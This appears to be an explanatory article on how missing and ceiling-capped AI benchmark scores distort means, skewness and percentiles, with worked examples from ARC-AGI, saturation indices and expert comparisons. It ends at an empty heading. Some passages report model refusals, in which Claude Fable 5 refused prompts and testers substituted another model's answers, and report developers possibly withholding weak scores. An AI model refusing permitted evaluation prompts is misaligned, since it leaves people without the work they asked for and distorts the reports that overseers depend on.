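# Missing and capped AI benchmark scores: what normal imputation does to means, skewness and percentiles

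## Benchmark scores, ceilings and filled-in values

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's benchmark score is the share of tasks it gets right, usually given as a percentage. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and outside testers add their own. To compare models, people collect these scores in a table with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. The table usually has gaps, since nobody runs every model on every test. An analyst who needs a complete table to take an average or trace a trend may fill the gaps with values from a statistical model, commonly the normal distribution, which is a symmetric bell-shaped curve. This causes problems when many scores are close to the maximum, because such scores do not follow a bell curve.

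ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps for its three ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, is a compact example. In late November 2026 it had 38 rows and three columns of scores. Of the 114 cells, 20 were empty, and 19 of those were in the column for the newest test, ARC-AGI-3. A few of the rows:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
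| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 98.5% | 92.5% | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.5% | 93.3% | — |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| Dots3-Note Preview | — | 76.8% | — |

A dash marks a score that nobody measured or nobody published. The two cases look the same in the table, although what an analyst may fill in depends heavily on why the score is missing.

### Ceilings and saturation

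The ARC-AGI-1 column has a different problem. Of the 37 models with a score, ten have exactly 98.5% and none has more. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, so they are not equally capable. The ceiling of ARC-AGI-1, the highest score a model can get in practice, appears to be 98.5%. ARC Prize does not explain the tie in its table. Errors in the answer key can push a ceiling below 100%, because a model loses the point when it correctly solves a task whose listed answer is wrong. Whatever the cause, a score at the ceiling is capped, or "right-censored" in statistical terms, which means that the model's ability is at least that high and may be higher.

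Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the benchmark's ceiling, as far as that ceiling can be inferred from the data. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. For example, five models might all score 30%, and a better model might still score higher. Using an index based on this definition of saturation, they found that nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks they examined were saturated.

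ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a ceiling depends on the way testers run the test. The benchmark puts a model into small turn-based games without instructions and scores how efficiently it plays, not just the share of tasks it solves. For each level of a game, the score is a human baseline number of actions divided by the number the model needs, squared (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The baseline comes from the middle of its human testers' results. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores $(10/100)^2$, or 1%. Credit for a level stops growing once the model is 15% more efficient than the baseline, and a game's total score cannot exceed 100%.

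The designers thus built in the ceiling, and it already limits the scores of strong models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which the model used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline and scored 98.6%. A model that matched the baseline on every level would have scored 100%.

In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on this benchmark. In November GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% with one harness and, as *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports, 70.3% with another. A harness is the software around a model that passes it the tasks and manages its memory. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so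 that earlier work stays usable. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the effect of these features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2%, but in the foundation's table GPT-6.2 has 100% and Fable 5.2 has 97.72%. The table seems to mix setups, since its figures for GPT-6.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores, while Argon's score on the standard harness is 49.8%.

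Whether a model has reached a benchmark's ceiling therefore depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra could gain about thirty more points on the standard harness but none with the adapter. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not address this difference when it calls ARC-AGI-3 saturated based on a 99.9% score; the same model scored 62.7% on the standard harness. Before imputing a missing score, an analyst has to decide which setup it would have come from.

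### The shape of scores near a ceiling

Four numbers describe most of what matters about a set of scores. Take five invented ones: 70, 90, 95, 97 and 98. Their mean, the sum divided by five, is 90. Their standard deviation expresses how far scores typically lie from the mean: square the five distances from 90, average the squares and take the square root, which gives 10.4. (Many programs divide by one less than the number of scores, which makes the result slightly larger.)

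A percentile is the value below which a given percentage of the distribution lies. The 50th percentile, or median, is 95 here, with two scores below it and two above. Software has to interpolate other percentiles for so short a list, and a common rule gives 97.6 for the 90th.

Skewness measures how lopsided a set of scores is. It is the average of the cubed distances from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each distance and gives large distances more weight. The score of 70 contributes −8,000 to the sum of cubes and the other four scores together contribute only 980, so the skewness is −1.26. A symmetric set has a skewness of zero, and a negative value means that the long tail is on the side of the low scores.

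Scores near a ceiling tend to have negative skewness, and the reason shows up even with a single model. Suppose a test has $n$ independent questions and the model has the same chance $p$ of getting each one right. The number of right answers varies from run to run around a mean of $np$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For one question, the average cubed distance from the mean is

$$p(1-p)^3 - (1-p)p^3 = p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

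For independent questions these quantities add up, so the whole test has $np(1-p)(1-2p)$. Dividing by the cube of the standard deviation leaves

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

With 100 questions and $p = 0.5$, the skewness is zero and the standard deviation is 5 questions. The ceiling is ten standard deviations above the mean, so it has almost no effect. With $p = 0.97$, the skewness is $-0.94/\sqrt{2.91}$, or about −0.55, and the standard deviation is 1.7 questions, which puts the ceiling only 1.76 standard deviations above the mean. The model can score at most three questions above its average of 97 but can fall five or six below it on a bad run. A perfect score is weak evidence of a perfect success rate, because this model will get all 100 questions right in about one run out of 21 ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$).

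A longer test reduces this kind of lopsidedness: with 10,000 questions and the same $p$, the skewness is only −0.055. But the formula covers only the luck of one model. A column in a score table holds many models of different ability, and there the ceiling squeezes the strong ones together while the weak ones trail off below, however long the test is. The 37 published ARC-AGI-1 scores have a mean of 89.7%, a median of 94.5% and a skewness of about −3.3. (One entry, at 22.7%, accounts for most of that last figure. Skewness is sensitive to single outliers.)

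### Filling the holes

Imputation means filling in missing values. *Should a Normal Imputation Model Be Modified to Impute Skewed Variables?* (von Hippel, 2013) outlines a procedure in which the analyst fits a model to the observed values, draws random values from it to replace the missing ones, and then analyses the completed data. In normal imputation, the draws come from a normal distribution. Its centre may be the same for every missing value, or it may follow a regression line, so that an AI model with a higher ARC-AGI-2 score tends to get a higher imputed ARC-AGI-3 score.

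The ARC-AGI-3 column provides an example of the crudest form of normal imputation, ignoring the mixture of harnesses. Nineteen models have a score and nineteen do not. The observed scores have a mean of 40.2% and a standard deviation of 43.0 percentage points. The analyst draws nineteen values from a normal curve with that mean and standard deviation, puts them in the empty cells, and computes summary statistics from all 38 scores. About a quarter of the curve lies below 0% or above 100%, so about five of the nineteen imputed scores will typically be impossible.

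An impossible imputed score, such as −12%, can be harmless if the analyst only wants a mean, because other draws err in the opposite direction. Changing it to zero can make the estimate worse, because that pushes the mean upwards. Von Hippel argues that imputed values need to behave like real ones in the analysis that follows, even if they don't look like them.

A single round of draws has another weakness, which would remain even if the curve had the right shape. Once the nineteen draws are in the table, an ordinary calculation treats them as measurements and returns the precision that 38 real scores would justify. Multiple imputation deals with this by repeating the work. The analyst makes several completed tables, say twenty, each with fresh draws, and computes the summary in every one. Each round also starts from a slightly different mean and standard deviation, because the observed scores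 do not pin these down exactly (the mean of the nineteen has a standard error of about 10 points). The final estimate is the average of the twenty results, and the spread among them reveals how far the answer hangs on values nobody observed. In the rules that the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1987, the variance of the final estimate is

$$T = W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)B,$$

where $m$ is the number of completed tables, $W$ the average variance that the ordinary calculation gives within one table, and $B$ the variance between the results from different tables. If the gaps hardly affect the summary, $B$ is small and little changes. Repetition does nothing about the shape, however. If the true distribution is lopsided, twenty sets of draws from a bell are wrong in the same way twenty times over.

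How much normal imputation distorts the results depends on the summary statistic. Von Hippel's criterion is that an imputation model needs to preserve only the features of the distribution that the later analysis uses. A normal curve is defined by its mean and standard deviation, and the analyst takes both from the data. If the AI models without scores resemble those with scores, the completed column will on average keep roughly the right mean and spread. Its percentiles can still be wrong, because a normal curve's median always equals its mean and its 90th percentile always lies 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the observed scores look like.

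In the ARC-AGI-3 column, ten of the nineteen observed scores are at about 10% or below and six are above 96%, with only three in between. The median observed score is 10.05%. After normal imputation, the median of the completed column rises to around 30%, while the mean stays near 40%. *Imputation under non-normal distributions*, from Stef van Buuren's textbook, explains more generally that departures from normality usually matter little for a mean but can matter substantially for a percentile.

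No study seems to have directly tested whether a normal model preserves the percentiles that people report about AI systems when many scores are at a benchmark's ceiling. The answer therefore has to come from statistical work on other skewed data and related evidence from AI evaluations, with worked calculations to connect the two.

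## Working out why a score is missing or at the ceiling

Drawing values for the nineteen empty ARC-AGI-3 cells from the nineteen filled ones assumes that the two groups of models are alike. If the models without a score are mostly strong ones, the draws will be too low on average, and using a distribution with a better shape will not fix that. So an analyst has to find out why each score is missing, or at least make a defensible guess, before choosing an imputation method.

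### Three missing-data mechanisms

Statisticians distinguish three missing-data mechanisms, following Rubin's work in the 1970s. Let $M$ be 1 if a score is missing and 0 if it is present. Let $Y_{\text{obs}}$ be the scores shown in the table and $Y_{\text{mis}}$ the unknown scores marked by dashes.

Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of these values:

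$$P(M=1 \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = P(M=1).$$

Suppose a testing group can afford to run a benchmark on only half of the models on its list and picks that half at random. The mean and percentiles of the tested models' scores then differ only by chance from those of the full list.

Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of a gap depends only on values that the analyst can see:

$$P(M=1 \mid Y_{\text{obs}}, Y_{\text{mis}}) = P(M=1 \mid Y_{\text{obs}}).$$

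The term "missing at random" is unfortunate because such gaps can be highly systematic. Suppose a group runs a costly new benchmark only on models that scored at least 70% on an older one. Five models have old scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and each would score exactly 20 points lower on the new test. The group observes new scores of 50, 60 and 70, which have a mean of 60, but the mean for all five models is 50. Regressing the new scores on the old ones gives 30 and 40 for the missing scores, which brings the mean back to 50. This works because untested models would do as well on the new test as tested models with the same old score.

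Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among models whose visible scores are the same. Suppose developers run the new benchmark themselves and publish only results above 50%. Among the models with 70% on the old test, half score 40% on the new one and half score 60%, so only the scores of 60% are published. A regression on the published scores predicts 60% for the other models as well, so the completed table has a mean of 60% for this group when the true mean is 50%. Readers can't detect this error from the published scores, because the table would look the same if all these models scored 60% and some had gone untested by accident.

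Ordinary imputation, whether it uses a normal model or another one, assumes that scores are missing at random. Whether they are depends on how people test models and publish results, so you cannot determine it from the table alone.

### Four cases that look alike

Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, compared the public scores of Indian AI models with those of four leading models and several others closer in size to the Indian ones. They ran no tests themselves and used the scores they could find in August 2026. Many of their cells read "not reported", which they explain may mean that nobody ran the test, that someone ran it but didn't disclose the result, that the developer left it out for strategic reasons, or that the test does not apply. If the test does not apply, there is nothing to impute. For example,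 the Indian system Varya generates videos, so it has no score on a test of video understanding.

A score may be missing because nobody ran the test, because the developer kept the result private, or because the developer dropped a saturated benchmark. All three leave a dash. If a model took the test and hit the ceiling, its score looks like any other number.

Some scores are missing because the test was never run, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model's ability. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention requirement would have exposed its private questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. This gap was not completely random, because the requirement affected one of the strongest models of the time, so the average of the tested models would be a poor guess for its score.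 An imputation that uses the model's other scores is more likely to be close.

The same article describes missing answers that don't show up as missing scores in a table. Fable 5 refused some prompts, and in some tests an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top with these substitute answers, but significantly lower where testers counted refusals as failures. In effect, the testers had already imputed the missing answers, with zeros or with another model's answers, before recording a score.

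Outsiders can rarely prove that a developer ran a benchmark and kept the result private. Agarwal and Jain found no score for Claude Opus 5 on three coding benchmarks (DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Vibe Code Bench), although the model had the highest score in their survey on a fourth, SWE-bench Pro (79.2%). The best scores they found on the three were 73.0%, 88.8% and 80.5%, so saturation is not an obvious explanation. Anthropic may not have run these tests, or may have had no use for the results. If it withheld the scores because they were disappointing, they are missing not at random and are lower than the model's other results would predict.

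**Dropped because of saturation.** None of the four leading models in the survey, which include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, has a published score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The Indian model Sarvam-105B scored 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, but it is weaker than GPT-5.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 78.7% against 94.1%. The missing MMLU scores are therefore those of the strongest models, and an analyst who filled them in from the published scores alone would rate GPT-5.6 about level with weaker models. Two older coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, show the same pattern.

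Agarwal and Jain attribute these omissions mainly to saturation, which is plausible but inferred from who reports which scores. They also warn that a developer may leave out a benchmark for reasons of cost, strategy or positioning. The three coding benchmarks without a Claude Opus 5 score are a good reason to take this warning seriously. An analyst who fills in "about 98%" for every score missing from a strong model will sometimes replace a poor result with a high one.

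**Measured but at the ceiling.** OpenAI reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Software for missing data will leave this score unchanged because the cell isn't empty. That is correct if the score is used as the share of tasks the model completed, but as a measure of the model's ability, it is capped. The same announcement reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It is less clear whether this score is capped, because that depends on whether anyone could have scored 99%.

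### Ceilings below 100%

Wrong answer keys are one reason why a perfect score may be impossible. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists, each with its contributor's own solution, and gave them to five AI agents. GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49. Several of those 49 were initially marked wrong, until the contributors rechecked their solutions and found subtle errors. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

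The paper does not give the number of corrections. If there were three, Astra would have scored 46 out of 50 (92%) under the uncorrected key, and a perfect model would have scored 94%. Even on the corrected test, 100% may be unattainable. The one problem Astra missed was to find an equation that produces a given curve. No agent solved it, and Chandra and colleagues admit that its solution involves some play on the wording of the question. They also found two prompts that did not fully specify their conventions, and adjusted the key to accept the agents' choices.

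A little arithmetic shows what wrong keys do to a column of scores. If a share $e$ of the keys is wrong, a model solves a share $p$ of the problems, and it never hits on a wrong listed answer by luck, its expected score is

$$p(1-e),$$

provided that the errors fall evenly on easy and hard problems. The ceiling is $1-e$. With $e = 6\%$, a model that solves 98% of the problems loses 5.9 points. The weakest agent in the physics test, GLM 5.3, solved 42% and would lose 2.5. Wrong keys thus squeeze the scores together as well as lowering them. In practice the squeeze is probably worse, because people are more likely to make mistakes on hard problems, which only the strong models would have got right.

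In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed six physics benchmarks and attributed only 19 of 308 apparent errors to the AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They attributed 194 to flawed questions or reference answers and 95 to the grading. One grading program gave zero credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because its key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

After the review, the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The first comparison is more trustworthy because the experts repaired 29 of the 50 CMT-Benchmark questions and discarded only one. On Humanity's Last Exam they excluded flawed questions, which reduced the set from 202 to 116. They had looked for flaws there only among questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt,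 and removing such questions raises a score by itself. Ansari and colleagues reply that the model had often solved the excluded questions correctly. A reader who saw only the 61% in a table could not tell that flawed questions had put much of the remaining 39 points out of reach.

Software benchmarks have a similar weakness, because they grade answers with test programs instead of an answer key. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a benchmark of real programming problems on which the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions. That is at least 16.4% of the whole benchmark (27.6% × 59.4%). A model that solved every problem but passed none of the faulty tests would therefore score at most 83.6%, and the record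 of 80.9% was already close to that ceiling. This estimate is rough, because a model can pass a faulty test by luck or because it saw the expected solution in training. Still, it shows that a developer can have good reason to drop a benchmark even when the top score is well below 100%.

Questions without a single right answer also lower the ceiling. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, compared the best scores on different types of benchmark. Where the top models' scores had bunched together, they were nearly perfect on mathematics tests but well below 100% on more ambiguous question sets, such as Natural Questions and QuAC.

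### An index of saturation

Majumdar measured this bunching with the saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues. They gathered candidate benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers and from the research literature, kept 60 text-only ones with usable public leaderboards, and noted the five best scores on each. Let $s_1$ be the best score and $s_5$ the fifth best, both as fractions, and $n$ the number of test questions. The index is

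$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n^{\alpha}}},$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ as the default. SE is an estimate of how much the gap between the two scores could vary by chance. If the gap is small by comparison, $R$ is close to 0 and $S$ is close to 1.

On MATH-500 the best score was 99.2% and the fifth best 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so

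$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0079 + 0.0177}{22.4}} \approx 0.034, \qquad R \approx \frac{0.010}{0.034} \approx 0.30, \qquad S \approx 0.92.$$

Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 "high" and values from 0.9 "very high". Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7, and 14 of these reached 0.9.

The result depends heavily on the exponent $\alpha$. The usual formula for the standard error of a percentage has $\alpha = 1$. Akhtar and colleagues chose a smaller value because a few of their benchmarks have so many questions that they would otherwise dominate the results. With the same MATH-500 scores but $\alpha = 1$, the standard error falls to 0.007, $R$ rises to 1.40 and $S$ drops to 0.14, which they would call "low".

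Their own sensitivity analysis shows that this is typical. They sort the index into five bins, from very low to very high, and compare the default with other settings:

| Change from the default | Benchmarks that stay in the same bin | Rank correlation with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 48.3% | 0.92 |
| $\alpha = 0$ | 23.3% | 0.88 |
| $\alpha = 1$ | 18.3% | 0.92 |

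The ranking of the benchmarks is robust, so it is reasonable to say that one benchmark is more saturated than another on this index. The labels are less reliable, and the figure of 29 out of 60 depends on the default. With $\alpha = 1$, every standard error would shrink, so that figure could only stay the same or fall.

The index also leaves out half of the definition of saturation, that scores are near the ceiling. It measures whether the top models' scores are close together and uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated general benchmark, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which under the definition may well be stagnation rather than saturation.

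A missing score from a newer and stronger model can be much higher than the leading scores if the benchmark is stagnating, but not if it has a true ceiling just above them. In slides for their paper, Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI-1 as an example of a plateau that can end with a technical breakthrough. Scores imputed for the next generation from that plateau would have been far too low. With today's ten-way tie at the top of that column, $R$ is 0 and $S$ is 1 for any $\alpha$.

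### Which gaps ordinary imputation can fill

Scores that are missing because nobody ran the test come closest to being missing at random, provided the imputation model includes whatever the testers used to decide which AI models to test, such as earlier scores, developer or release date. Scores that a developer saw and kept private are usually not missing at random, because the decision to withhold them depended on the scores themselves.

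Dropped benchmarks are harder to handle. If a developer stopped running MMLU because its previous model had already scored close to the maximum, the decision depended on a published score, so the missing score is missing at random in the formal sense. But when all the leading developers do this, the column contains no recent strong models to fit the regression to. The regression has to extrapolate into the range where the ceiling makes the relationship between benchmarks curve. Sarvam-105B has 90.6% on MMLU, and GPT-5.6 is 15.4 points ahead of it on GPQA Diamond. Any straight line through Sarvam's scores that rises by more than 0.61 MMLU points per GPQA point will predict an MMLU score above 100% for GPT-5.6.

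When a score is capped, the missing value is the model's ability, and it is missing because it is high. Deleting capped scores and imputing them from the rest would be a mistake, because many draws would fall below a level the model is known to have reached. The rule that hides the ability is known exactly, unlike a developer's publication policy. Methods for capped data use this rule, but there are limits to what they can recover.

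A reader can often narrow down why a score is missing using only the score table and the internet. Release dates are the easiest thing to check first. If a model is older than the benchmark, probably nobody went back to test it. If a developer published scores on a benchmark for several generations of models and stopped once they reached the high nineties, saturation is a likely reason. The benchmark's age is a weaker hint. Akhtar and colleagues rated 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old as saturated and 54.5% of those over five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant.

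It also helps to compare how models with and without a score on one benchmark did on the others. In the ARC Prize table, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Claude Opus 5.5 have no ARC-AGI-3 score, but both beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. The observed ARC-AGI-3 mean of 40.2% is therefore a bad guess for the two stronger models. If the two groups differ clearly across a whole column, the scores are not missing completely at random. Finding no difference does not prove that scores are missing at random, because proving that would require the missing scores.

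Third-party scores come closest to showing why a developer left out a score. When an outside tester has measured a model on the omitted benchmark, the analyst can hide that score, impute it and compare the two values. If the measured scores are consistently lower than the imputed ones, developers have probably been withholding weak results. If the measured scores are higher and close to the ceiling, saturation is the better explanation. The comparison is only fair if the test setups match, and it is often impossible. Agarwal and Jain found only developer-reported scores in six of their eight capability areas.

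## Which percentiles AI evaluations report

If normal imputation does the most harm to percentiles, its effect on AI evaluations depends partly on how often they report percentiles. They mostly report means. A benchmark score is itself the mean of answers marked 1 or 0. *From Small to Large* (2026) ranks language models by their mean accuracy on 3,076 medical questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological skills relevant to biosecurity, averages each model's accuracy over ten runs and compares it with the mean score of human experts.

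Reported means can also be based on incomplete data. ABC-Bench corrects its averages for refusals and flags a result as low-confidence if the model refused at least half of the samples. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of the 279 questions in a virology test because they require images.

Percentiles do turn up in four places: in the spread of scores across AI models, in comparisons with people, in the variation of one model's answers, and at the ends of confidence intervals. Each describes a different distribution, so a ceiling or a missing score affects each in a different way. (The "50%" and "80%" in a time horizon are chances of success on a task, not percentiles.)

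### The best models for a given amount of training

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of compute for initial training. It uses results from about 7,000 models on six benchmarks to estimate the 98th percentile of scores among finished models whose initial training used about the same compute. At $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, the 98th percentile is a score of 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems.

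An ordinary regression minimises squared errors, which makes the line run through the middle of the data. To reach the upper edge, Zhang and colleagues use the pinball loss. Let $r$ be a model's score minus the height of the curve at its level of compute, and let $\tau$ be the desired percentile as a fraction. The loss is

$$\rho_\tau(r) = \max\big(\tau r,\ (\tau-1)r\big).$$

With $\tau = 0.98$, a model 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the loss and a model 10 points below it adds 0.2. Raising the curve by one point subtracts 0.98 from the loss for every model above it and adds 0.02 for every model below. This lowers the total loss as long as more than 2% of the models are above the curve, so the fitted curve has 98% of the models below it.

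A curve fitted through the best scores would partly reflect how many models people happened to train at each level of compute, because the best of 200 models will usually beat the best of 20 even if both groups come from the same distribution. A percentile does not climb with the number of models in this way, and one can check the curve against later models, about 98% of which should fall below it. A developer planning a budget wants to know what a competent team can reliably achieve, and a percentile is closer to that than the best score is.

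Outliers are another reason. One small model, Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the second-best model built on the same base scored 36%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate this case, but they note that isolated high scores can come from overfitting to a benchmark or from leaked questions.

This protection against outliers requires many models. If the top two of 25 scores were 83% and 36%, the usual interpolation rule would put the 98th percentile at 60%, about halfway between them. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting one smooth curve to thousands of models.

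Most score tables are much smaller. In a column of 20 models sorted from lowest to highest score, a common rule places the 95th percentile at position $1 + 0.95 \times 19 = 19.05$, which is almost exactly the second-best score. Another common rule places it at $0.95 \times 21 = 19.95$, which is almost exactly the best. Both rules interpolate between the top two scores, so the other 18 matter only in being lower. If the top two scores are 90% and 98%, the first rule gives 90.4% and the second 97.6%.

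Suppose also that the third-best score is 85%, the mean of all twenty is 70%, and the best model's score goes missing. By the first rule, the 95th percentile of the remaining nineteen scores falls by 4.9 points to 85.5%, while the mean falls by only 1.5 points.

We can learn little about the wider population of models even from a column with no missing scores. If we choose 20 models at random, there is a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) that they all score below the population's 95th percentile. We would need 59 models to bring that chance below 5%.

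A ceiling, by contrast, makes the upper percentiles look very stable. Ten models tie at the top of the ARC-AGI-1 column, so the 75th percentile and every higher one are exactly 98.5%. One or two missing scores would hardly change these percentiles, even though the ten models differ in ability.

Zhang and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve whose plateau is estimated from the data and can change. For models with 13 billion parameters, their estimate of the 98th percentile on MATH Lvl 5 rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

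Bunched scores also create a technical problem. To keep the fitting numerically stable, they replace the sharp corner of the pinball loss with a smooth bend:

$$\tilde\rho_\tau(r) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(1+e^{\kappa r}\right) + (\tau-1)r, \qquad \kappa = 50.$$

The two versions differ only in a narrow band around $r = 0$, but near a ceiling most models may be in that band. In the extreme case where every model scores exactly 90%, the 98th percentile is 90%, but the smoothed loss is lowest where $1/(1+e^{-50r}) = 0.02$. This gives $r = -0.078$, which puts the curve at 97.8%.

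The main check on the method would not reveal such an overshoot. Zhang and colleagues fitted their curves to older models, counted how many newer models scored below the curves, and found that the share was within two percentage points of 98% on four of the six benchmarks. A curve above every newer model would also pass, because 100% is two points from 98%. The check is much better at detecting curves that are too low, such as the one for MATH Lvl 5.

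Missing models are a problem for any percentile across models, because the leaderboard that supplied most of these data never covered every model and closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested another 2,400 models. On most benchmarks, the curves fitted to the leaderboard data stayed above the best new scores. The main exceptions were again on MATH Lvl 5.

### Comparisons with people

AI developers also use percentiles to compare a model with human experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses "80th-percentile expert performance" as a threshold in three tests of biological knowledge. A model that exceeds this threshold may be able to help a novice create a known biological threat.

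| Test | Experts | Threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 | 54% | 43.5% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 | 36.4% | 48.0% |

The virology threshold comes from the nonprofit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and the 78th percentile of their scores was 30.8%. OpenAI rounded this to 31% and used it as a conservative estimate of the 80th percentile.

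These thresholds describe the scores of small groups of experts. In a group of twelve, the 80th percentile lies between the third- and fourth-best scores. If the twelve are a random sample of all such experts, the range from the sixth-best score to the best, which spans the top half of the group, has only about a 91% chance of containing the true 80th percentile. Whether a model's 12-point lead is larger than that range depends on how widely the experts' scores vary.

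Answers are missing when a model refuses a question. In a fourth test, OpenAI uses a threshold of 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question. An older model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% there, but 83.8% when OpenAI counted every refusal as a right answer. The method of filling in missing answers alone determines whether the model falls above or below the threshold. Counting refusals as right makes sense in a safety test, where underestimating a model is worse than overestimating it, but it would be odd in a general ranking of ability.

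Human scores can have gaps too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a human reference score for a test on pathogens and notes that each expert answered only their own subset of the questions. An expert with an easy subset will score higher than an equally good expert with a hard one, which distorts the percentiles even if the average is correct.

ARC-AGI-3 has a less obvious gap of this kind. As *VISTA* (2026) explains, the human baseline for a level is the upper median of the number of actions needed by only those first-time players who completed it. Ten people tried each game. Suppose six finish a level in 10, 12, 15, 20, 30 and 50 actions and four give up. The upper median of the six is 20. If the four are counted as needing more than 50 actions, the upper median of all ten is 50. A model that needs 50 actions scores $(20/50)^2$, or 16%, against the first baseline and 100% against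 the second.

A percentile rank gives the percentage of people who scored lower than the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) compares a specialised model with 57 scores from human experts on two tasks involving RNA sequences. The model ranked above the 95th percentile on a prediction task, so at most two of the 57 human scores were better. It ranked around the 84th percentile on a task of generating sequences.

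Both ranks are for the best of ten submissions. The best of ten scores drawn at random from the human distribution would land above the 93rd percentile half the time, because $0.5^{1/10} \approx 0.933$, and at or below the 84th only about one time in six. This comparison is rough, since ten submissions from one model are not independent and the human scores may themselves be the best of several attempts. Still, a rank at the 84th percentile for the best of ten does not show that a typical submission beats a typical expert.

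The comparison group can also be AI-generated. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of 72 machine-learning problems, OpenAI had AI generate strong reference solutions with extra computation, then ranked GPT-6 Astra's solutions among them. A rank of 100% would mean that a solution beat every reference solution by any margin, small or large.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a bar exam, around the 90th percentile of test-takers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) recounts an objection by Martínez (2023) that the percentile estimate used people who took the exam in Illinois in February, many of whom had failed in July and were weaker than test-takers in general. The objection concerns only GPT-4's percentile, since 298 points would rank lower among stronger test-takers.

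Percentile ranks also have ceilings. GPT-4 got the top grade in AP Biology, a school exam, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows it at the 85th percentile, the highest rank possible, because 15% of students get that grade. Even without such a tie, a model can get close to the top percentile well before it gets a perfect score. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compared the two models with 1,255 residents on a plastic surgery exam. Going from 51% to 78% correct answers raised the rank from the 3rd percentile to the 97th, so the remaining 22 percentage points could add at most three more percentile points.

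### One model's answers

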